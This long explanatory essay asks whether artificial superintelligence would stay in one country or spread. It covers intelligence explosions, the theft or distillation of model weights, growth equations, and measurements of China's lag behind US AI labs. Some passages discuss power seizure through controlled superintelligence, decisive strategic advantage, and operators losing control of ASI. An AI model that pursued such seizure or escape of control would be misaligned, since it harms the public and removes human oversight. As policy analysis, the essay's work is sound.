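# Would artificial superintelligence stay in one country or spread to every country and person?

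## What is being asked, and the terms it is asked in

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. As of December 2026 nobody has publicly shown such a system, but several companies are trying to build one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta and the Chinese firm Alibaba among them. Many people in the field expect AI to do much of the remaining work, because a system that is good at AI research can help build a better system, and the better one can help more. If that process ran fast enough, the country where it began might end up as the only one with ASI, or other countries might have it too within months.

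The answer matters because concentrating superintelligence and spreading it carry different dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists the challenges of very fast AI progress, including a seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence and new destructive technologies such as bioweapons and drone swarms. A seizure of power is easier if superintelligence has a single controller, while giving it to everyone gives more people the means to make such weapons.

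### Two stories with one beginning

Suppose a laboratory in one country trains a model that can do the work of the laboratory's best researchers. The laboratory runs a hundred thousand copies day and night to build a better model. After a few months they succeed, the better model takes over the job, and the human staff can no longer follow most of what it does. The nearest foreign rival is about eight months behind.

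Two outcomes are possible from here. In the first, the laboratory keeps its files secure and its government gets involved. By the time the rival has a model that matches its own researchers, the leader has a system many generations more advanced, along with missile defences and hacking tools that no human team could have designed. The leader's government orders the rival to shut down its programme. The rival cannot refuse, and from then on only one country has ASI.

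In the other case, new weapons take the leader years to build even with ASI designing them, because factories and test ranges can't work as fast as the ASI does. The rival copies some of the leader's files, starts its own run of self-improvement and has ASI before the leader can stop it. A third country then gets ASI too. Later, a developer publishes a similarly capable system, chips get cheaper, and ordinary people run it at home.

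Both endings are invented, but each has a serious argument behind it. Amadori and colleagues, who sorted published expert statements into three camps, call the view behind the single-holder ending the dominance doctrine. Its proponents hold that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen, so even a small head start becomes impossible to make up. The many-holders ending rests on the fixed-target argument, which concerns the trigger capability: the level of AI research ability at which a run of self-improvement can start, given enough computing power. According to this argument, that level does not move, so rivals reach it sooner or later however far ahead the leader is, through their own research or through spying, theft, blackmail or copying.

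### Models, chips and self-improvement

An AI model consists of its weights, an enormous list of numbers that a rival would have to copy. During training, a program gives the model examples or tasks and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the outputs. The weights are then stored in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model, which means giving it work and computing its answers. Most leading companies keep their best weights private and sell access to the answers. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file so that others can run and change the model.

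Compute is the chips and running time available for training models, running them and doing experiments. Training a model is one very large job, while running it is a small job that the owner can repeat as many times as the chips allow, so a company that has finished training a model can put many copies to work at once. This already happens to some extent. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL.

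Besides chips, developers need algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better models with the same compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, that spending on them has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. The product is 11.25, which the study rounds down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". On these numbers, a year's worth of methods is worth as much as tripling the number of chips, so a spy who steals them gains something comparable to a very large data centre. Developers can also learn from a model without access to its files through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

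The idea that machines could take over the improvement of machines goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would also design better machines than any human could. Those machines would be better designers still, and human ability would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of ordinary progress happen in months or less.

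MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that compute for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year while the cost of running a model of given ability fell about tenfold, which together would allow 25 times as many copies each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. So if AI's contribution to research ever matches the human one, and these trends hold, total research effort would start to grow at something like AI's rate. The weak point is the assumption that the trends hold. More researchers also do not make proportionally more discoveries when their experiments compete for the same chips, and Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems such growth usually levels off into an S-shaped curve. Whether an intelligence explosion could start is a separate question from how fast and how long it could run.

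An intelligence explosion does not strictly require people to drop out of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and describes two other futures. In the first, progress stalls and today's abilities spread widely. In the second, AI does most of the labour while people continue to choose directions and judge results, and the gains still compound until the human part becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic thinks the evidence so far points to the second.

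By late 2026, AI did much of the laboratories' research work but made few of the decisions. In August, Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision; Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The 26% is a rough figure from an interested party, since Claude also did the grading, on a catalogue drawn from about 15,000 tasks. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October, its agents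 finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. The outside evaluators at METR, quoted by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, found that Anthropic was working twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier.

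### Leads, gaps and decisive advantages

Arguments about catching up often confuse the lead with the capability gap. The lead is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a rival reaching the same one. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them at one moment. A lead can stay at six months while the gap grows enormously. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a leader six months ahead has about 3 times as much effective compute as its rival. If an intelligence explosion raised the growth to a thousandfold a year (a made-up rate, for illustration), the same lead would mean about 32 times as much. Nobody knows how much extra ability 32 times the effective compute would give, and much of the disagreement over whether superintelligence would have one holder or several depends on the answer.

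People also mean different things by "superintelligence". Patel, a podcaster who expects it by 2030, describes AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A rival could reach Patel's threshold when the leader was already well past the higher one. Both would then have superintelligence by at least one definition, but the leader might still be able to do things the rival could not stop.

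A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others and keep doing so. This is different from a unipolar outcome, in which only one actor controls artificial superintelligence (ASI). A country could be the only one with ASI for a year and never gain a decisive advantage, for example because rivals still had nuclear weapons or could sabotage its data centres. In a multipolar outcome, in which several independent actors control ASI, one country could still have a decisive advantage if it were so far ahead that its rivals' systems made no difference.

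The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. One victorious state would fit that description. A world authority that several states with ASI had agreed to obey also seems to fit, and in that case the number of systems would be a poor guide to how many parties were in charge.

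### What could stay concentrated, and how far it could spread

"Will it stay in one country?" hides at least four questions, and the answers can differ.

If anyone builds ASI, someone will build it first, and no later theft or discovery will change that. By itself, being first settles very little about whether ASI will spread, because a country could be first by ten years or by a few days.

Running the system requires either the weights and enough chips or an account with someone who has both. These kinds of access are very different in practice, because a provider can close an account but can't take back copied weights. Access can also come in stages. For example, Anthropic's charts have separate entries for internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release.

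Improving the system, unlike just running it, requires compute for experiments and training, the algorithmic secrets, and people or machines able to do the research. For most technologies, the need for researchers protects the inventor, since a stolen jet engine does not come with the engineers who designed it. But a stolen model above the trigger capability can do the research itself, though the thief may still lack the chips to use it on any scale. Even so, the gap between running ASI and improving it could be much smaller than the history of other technologies would suggest.

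Last is control over what the system may do and for whom. The laboratory, the government above it, or a faction inside either one could have that control, and Amadori and colleagues doubt that a state that won an AI race could be sure of its own internal stability. It is also possible that nobody would have control. The dominance doctrine rests on the assumption that the operators of ASI keep it under control, while what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine is the prediction that they will lose it. If they do, asking which country holds ASI no longer means much.

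ASI could spread by one measure and not by another. Suppose one company builds ASI and sells access worldwide, but keeps the weights and methods secret and must follow its own government's rules about who may buy. People everywhere could use ASI, but no one outside that country could improve it or keep using it against that government's wishes.

ASI might spread to one rival power, to most states, or to individuals, and evidence for limited spread is weak evidence for wider spread. One rival with its own ASI is enough to end a unipolar outcome. That rival would probably be a state with a strong AI industry and a capable intelligence service, so its success would be little reason to expect that Portugal or Kenya could get ASI, and even less reason to expect that a person with a laptop could.

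Falling costs are the main reason to expect the longer steps. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Most governments could afford it first, and many private people later. But the calculation is for a fixed level of ability, and Genewein and colleagues point out that in contests such as cyber-defence both sides will want the strongest system available. Ten years is also a long time to wait if the leader is making years of progress in months.

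### The questions in order

Someone judging whether ASI would stay in one country needs to answer the following questions in order, because each answer changes how much the next one matters.

1. Is the trigger capability really a fixed level, and would a rival that reached it be able to start an intelligence explosion of its own?
2. How far behind are the rivals now, both in months and in ability?
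3. Could they shorten the distance by stealing weights or algorithmic secrets?
4. Could they shorten it by distillation, learning from the leader's model through its answers?
5. How far would the leader get before they arrived, by whichever route was quickest?
6. In that time, could the leader stop its rivals, or could they stop the leader?
7. If one rival does get through, who can follow: most states, or individuals too?
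8. What would a world with several holders of ASI be like, and what could governments and laboratories usefully do before it arrives?

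## The argument that rivals will reach the point where an intelligence explosion can start

The fixed-target argument combines a claim about how an intelligence explosion starts with a claim about how hard it is to keep anything secret. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) describes how one starts in Vernor Vinge's science fiction, where AI becomes godlike almost immediately after it reaches a certain threshold of capability. Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about this kind of event, though he doubts that it should be.

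The claim about secrets is older. In *lock down the labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a rival who steals a model's weights has matched years of the leader's work and spending. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) applies this argument to the capability that could start an intelligence explosion, saying that if China stole a superhuman automated researcher, the American lead would vanish at the worst possible moment.

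With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. An intelligence explosion can start once AI reaches a certain level of ability at AI research (the trigger capability), given enough compute.
2. That level stays where it is when the leader moves past it.
3. Rivals keep getting closer to it, through their own research or by taking or copying the leader's.
4. A rival that reaches it will have the compute and whatever else an explosion needs, and will choose to go ahead.
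5. Nobody stops the rival first.
6. So rivals will sooner or later start intelligence explosions of their own, however far ahead the leader is.

If the five premises are true, the conclusion follows. Concluding that several parties would hold ASI requires one more assumption, that a rival's intelligence explosion would continue until it produced superintelligence.

Rivals can get closer to the trigger (premise 3) through spying, weight theft, blackmail, distillation or independent discovery. Weight theft helps most, because the thief skips the research and the training runs and also gets automated researchers, which are part of what premise 4 requires. A rival that gets only algorithmic secrets from spying still has to train its own model, though with fewer chips. Blackmail is mostly a way to make an employee hand over weights or secrets, so it adds little of its own. Distillation requires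 access to the leader's model, and works only as far as one model can learn research ability from another's answers. Independent discovery is probably the slowest route, and the only one that better security at the leader's laboratories can't block.

The argument also depends less on a fixed trigger level if a rival steals the leader's newest model, because the rival then has whatever the leader has at the time, wherever that level is. A rival working alone has to reach the level itself, so its case depends heavily on premise 2.

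Some Chinese companies are at least aiming for the point where an intelligence explosion can start. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that the chief AI scientist of the internet company Tencent calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These are statements of ambition and give little evidence of how close either company is.

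A rival working alone would also learn something from the leader's success. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the Smyth Report, the official history of the American atomic bomb project, which the US government released five days after it bombed Hiroshima. Soviet scientists could not use the report to copy the project in every detail, but they learned how much effort it took and got hints about which methods might work and which probably would not. The physics of a bomb was the same in both countries, so the Soviet project is about as close as history comes to a rival pursuing a fixed goal. If a country went through an intelligence explosion, its rivals would get a similar hint just from seeing what its products could do.

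### Hiring the leader's own model

In another version of the argument, rivals catch up without committing a crime. Suppose GPT-6 builds GPT-7, GPT-7 builds GPT-8, and OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8. A rival buys access and uses GPT-8 to build its own GPT-9. This fast follower has paid for only one step, while OpenAI had to pay for all the earlier ones, and the follower might even take the lead.

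Starting from GPT-8 would save a rival work, but probably wouldn't let it overtake OpenAI. OpenAI would have had GPT-8 for some time before selling it, and would presumably be building GPT-9 meanwhile. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor the generation time. A follower who starts from the leader's latest system skips all the earlier generations but still has to build the next one, which the leader started on first.

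OpenAI could also refuse to help. It could forbid customers to use GPT-8 to build competing models, but it is unclear whether a ban would hold up in court or whether the model could reliably recognise a competitor's code. It would be safer to keep GPT-8 for internal use and sell something else: a weaker general model, a strong but narrow one, or products that GPT-8 had made. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers already use new systems internally first. However, OpenAI would lose revenue, which it may need for its next training run.

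A third possibility is to sell access but ration it, so that customers can't get enough compute to automate much research. This would be hard, because even a small share of a frontier company's output could do a lot of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 to do what a human researcher does in a day. That would make OpenAI's output equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way and assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. On these figures, a customer who bought 1% of the output would have the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. To hold a rival to the equivalent of 1,000, OpenAI would have to cap it at 0.005% of output and make sure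 that nobody else was buying on its behalf.

Keeping the model internal is therefore the better defence, as long as no rival steals the weights. A rival that did could run GPT-8 on its own chips, free of any terms of service and limited only by its hardware.

### What a rival needs besides a skilled model

Premise 1 mentions a level of ability and then adds "given enough compute", and much of the difficulty is in those last words.

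The ability needed to start an intelligence explosion may be quite narrow. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Patel expects the next few generations to be similarly lopsided but thinks this won't matter, because a system that was unusually good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and its successors would then be good at everything else. If so, a rival needs to match the leader only in AI research.

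Running the model may not be a great obstacle either. By the estimate above, a rival with a hundredth of OpenAI's chips for running models could field about 200,000 automated researchers. But those researchers would also need chips for experiments, and the evidence is mixed on how large the experiments must be. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs to be informative, Chan and colleagues think that better software alone could not sustain an explosion, even for the leader. If small experiments predict large results well enough, better software could be enough. The answer matters more for a rival short of chips than for the leader.

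Data is another constraint. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028, but in AI research, models can produce their own practice material by making a change and measuring whether it helped. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and artificial generation of data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. The datasets in the study were public, so rivals could use them too.

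GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. As long as any such tasks remain, a country that steals the model must also find people who can do them. Time may be a limit too, since a training run can take three months or more.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

A rival could have all of this and still get no explosion, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation to weigh the two effects. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then quality grows at the rate

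dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour adds and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so labour is proportional to quality: E = kA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate rises as A rises if r = λ/β is greater than 1, and progress fades if r is below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's historical estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but in two of them the 90% range extends below 1.

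The equation partly supports the fixed-target argument, because r depends on the research and not on who does it. If progress speeds up for the leader at a given stage, it should speed up for a rival at that stage too. But the acceleration requires E to grow along with A, which happens only when AI does most of the research. The trigger is therefore a degree of automation rather than a particular value of A, and the ability required is whatever lets AI do that much of the research.

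Compute affects the speed. Ord's version of the equation shows it separately:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Here C is the compute that goes into self-improvement and δ is the productivity of each researcher. C doesn't appear in the exponent of A, so on this model the progress of a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would still accelerate. With λ = 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the rival would take about 25 times as long to make the same progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make progress ten times faster within about 17 months. If that describes the leader, the rival would need about 35 years.

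That number is too unreliable to plan around, because it assumes that the rival never copies anything and because economists have tested equations of this kind only on growth of a few percent a year. But it does show that a rival could reach the trigger capability, start an explosion in the technical sense, and still progress far too slowly to matter.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that even a fully autonomous loop would currently have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. If he is right, premise 1 is false at present, and a rival who stole the leader's best model would gain a very productive research assistant but could not start an intelligence explosion with it. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one, but think the newest systems are probably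 getting close. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, which the companies mostly keep private.

### Whether the target moves

Premise 2 is plausible if it is only about skill. The leader's progress does not make the problems it has already solved harder for the next country, and those problems take less compute to solve over time. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability every 4.5 months. Over three years that is eight halvings, so a training run that takes 256,000 chips today would take 1,000. Genewein and colleagues use a slower rate, with the compute needed falling threefold a year, and at that rate the run would take about 9,500 chips.

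Meanwhile, staying in front gets more expensive. Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. Only the leader has to pay for the newest unit, and a country that wants the level of two years ago can get it for less. This is the best reason to think that many countries could reach a fixed target.

But rivals get this discount only if they have the methods behind it. If a laboratory keeps an improvement secret, they have to discover it themselves or steal it. Some methods also help less when a rival has less compute. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. A rival with limited hardware could therefore steal the leader's best method and find that it barely helps.

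So the leader can't raise the level of skill required, but it can make the other requirements harder to meet. It can buy up chips, stop publishing, and keep its strongest models off the market, and its government can restrict exports. These measures don't affect premise 2, but they weaken premise 4, which most versions of the argument assume without defence.

Premise 4 also includes a choice that some rivals might not make. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AI as capable as a person, but not yet in superintelligence. A government that didn't expect superintelligence might use its automated researchers to make cheaper products instead of starting an intelligence explosion. It would probably change its mind quickly once another country's explosion was under way.

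### No finish line

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney questions the idea of a threshold. The paper examines a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to get superintelligence alone. Delaney argues that such a state should fear a gap in capability, because there is no discrete point at which getting there a week before China would bring the United States supremacy. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China probably keeps its place in the world, whoever passes any particular milestone first.

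Delaney calls recursive self-improvement a "quite fuzzy and continuous" line as well, and the record so far supports this. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew over several months, with no single day when self-improvement began. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it.

The fixed-target argument can work without a sharp threshold. Even if the trigger is a range of capabilities rather than a single point, latecomers will reach it if it stays fixed. But the objection does leave much less reason to care whether they do. If the leader's systems are fifty generations past the trigger when a rival's first automated researcher starts work, both countries have reached the trigger capability and the argument's conclusion is true, but the rival might still be helpless.

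Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all result more likely. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, though they add that the spread of capabilities might preserve some balance. The argument rules out neither possibility, because its conclusion that rivals will start their own explosions "sooner or later" would hold whether they started three months or fifteen years after the leader.

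How weak the rival is when its intelligence explosion starts depends a good deal on how it gets there. Delaney considers the case in which China can still steal weights deep into the leader's intelligence explosion, and so keeps getting something close to the leader's current model. There may then never be a large gap, though China's shortage of compute could hold it back even with identical models. If China has to develop the capability itself, it starts with roughly what the leader had at the beginning. A long delay also makes premise 5 harder to defend, since it gives the leader more time to stop the rival.

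### What to check

Anyone using this argument should apply it to one named rival at a time and write down what that rival would have on the day it reached the trigger capability. The list should cover which model it would have and how it got it, how many chips it would have for running the model and for experiments, which staff would do the work AI still can't do, and how far ahead the leader would be by then. Each entry needs a date and evidence. The exercise has gone wrong if the entries would fit any other country equally well, or if the conclusion would be the same whether the rival reached the capability in six months or in twenty years.

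## How far behind the leaders the rivals are

People usually measure a lead by counting the months between when the leader's best model reached a given score on a set of tests and when a rival's model first matched it. In late 2026 the most important rival is China, and estimates of its lag range from a couple of weeks to nine months. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

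### Counting the months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out on August 7, 2025, scores 150.00. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, passed that level on April 20, 2026, with 151.60. By this measure, China was 256 days behind, or a little over eight months.

But K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5. American models first passed K2.6's score of 151.60 on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.45). Measured from that date, the lag is only five months. Both figures are correct, because new models raise the top score in jumps and the lag depends on the score at which it is measured. Small differences in score also affect the measured lag. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had come within 0.06 points of GPT-5 two weeks before K2.6, on an index where the margin of error is several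 points wide.

Epoch AI reduces the problem by averaging the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It redrew the test results at random many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. The average lag was four months. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher, it was six months.

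Open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models appeared that reason step by step before answering. At that rate, an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress.

These figures are for open-weight models from any country, but they are a fair guide to China because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly, using data from 2023 to December 2025, and found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag was never less than four months and reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first did better than GPT-4.

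### Two months behind or eight

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about two months old, but CAISI judged it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that the probability of model i solving task j is

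p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points means about three times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

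The gap between DeepSeek's V4 and GPT-5.5 varies widely by test. On competition maths problems, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, which tests rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train for it. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, ran V4 itself on cloud-based chips, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Eight months is therefore the better estimate of V4's lag, though a different choice of tests could still change it.

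The maths result also shows why a gap in percent is a poor substitute for one in months. When both models solve nearly every problem, their scores have to be close, however different the models are. In April, the month of CAISI's tests, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% for October, "the lowest on record". These figures can't be read as a single trend, because 6% in June can't be a record low in a series that had already reached 2.7% in April.

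### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The company said the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), which made it one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027.

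K3 was competing with very new American models. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, it launched 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Taken at face value, the release benchmarks suggested that China had caught up, and Axios drew that conclusion the day after K3's launch in the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

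The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were seven and twelve weeks old, which implies a lag of two to three months. K3 came first on one of the company's tests, in which models automate office software.

Other evaluators' results varied widely by skill. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported that K3 came first in web design but did poorly in expert mathematics. The British and American government institutes looked only at hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests: writing attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and breaking into a simulated company network in 32 steps.

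| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web design, rated by people | 1,679 | 1,631 | The Decoder |
| Multi-step work tasks, rated | 1,668 | 1,760 | Artificial Analysis |
| Hardest FrontierMath problems | about 39% | close to 90% for some | The Decoder |
| Average steps completed in network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Attacks that ran the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | UK AISI and CAISI |

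The institutes called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so its overall hacking score comes from a single set of 41 tasks. The simulated network also had no one defending it. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what customers can get from them. K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six and seven. K3 also beat GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at hacking, on both tests.

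People drew opposite conclusions from this. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as arguing that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months at least and more likely six. He thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, partly because Moonshot had reported every score at maximum effort, and the model typically produced far more text per problem than Fable or Sol did in similar tests. He also thought some of its ability came from distillation.

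The evidence fits a lag of two to six months better than one of a couple of weeks, with the higher end more likely for difficult technical work. If K3 were only a couple of weeks behind, it would be as good as Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that it wasn't, even in a ranking where K3 looked stronger than it did in the maths and hacking tests.

How Moonshot did it may matter more than the exact figure. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considered K3 the closest that open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had copied a new idea, reasoning models, before many American companies did. Moonshot instead scaled up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training tasks, with far fewer resources than its American competitors, and it can probably do so again.

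### Models the leaders have not released

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models internal.

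The sources are anonymous, but the public has seen some of the hidden ability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. In September, two months before the Axios report, JS Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that despite the companies' warnings, insiders were probably not seeing anything specific that justified much more alarm than the public evidence did. He was guessing about self-improvement, though, and the companies could have much stronger models without being close to an intelligence explosion.

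The correction for hidden models is simple arithmetic, if one knows how long each side waits before release:

true lead = public lag + leader's waiting time − rival's waiting time

If the public lag is six months, and the American company waits five months to release its model while the Chinese one waits one month, the true lead is ten months. These waiting times are invented, and outsiders rarely know the real ones. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which would bring the true lead closer to the public lag.

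If the American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would match the last public one within months, and every index would show the lag falling to zero, even though the true lead could be growing. This could already be happening on a small scale if safety worries are delaying releases. A narrowing public gap is therefore weaker evidence of catching up than it was when companies sold their best models as soon as they were ready.

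### From today's lag to the trigger capability

A lag of seven months means that China will have something like today's public American models in about seven months. It doesn't mean that China will be able to start an intelligence explosion by then, because people disagree about whether even the newest systems could start one.

A rival will reach the trigger capability in the time the leader still needs plus the rival's lag when the leader gets there. If an American company reaches it in twelve months and China is then eight months behind, China reaches it in twenty months. If an American company has already reached it privately, China could be less than a year away.

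The lag may also change before anyone reaches the trigger. Suppose that China is eight months behind and that the trigger is twelve months of ordinary progress beyond the American position. If the American company's own models double its speed, it gets there in six months. China, continuing at its old pace, needs twenty months, so its lag grows from eight months to fourteen. Chinese companies would avoid some of this delay if their own models also sped up their research or if they copied the American methods.

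The trigger depends on ability at AI research, but a general index mixes that ability with school science, competition maths and much else. A model could be close to the frontier in web design and far from it in designing experiments, or the reverse. If Moonshot or DeepSeek published the share of research that its models lead, as Anthropic has, that figure would help an assessor judge the distance to the trigger more than another ranking would.

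### Is the lag shrinking or growing?

China may be catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell to 6% in June 2026, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. Britain's AI Security Institute provides better evidence because its figures are in months. The Decoder reports that the institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

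The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also says the Chinese models perform near the frontier, but attributes much of their progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, American companies could widen their lead again by stopping the extraction.

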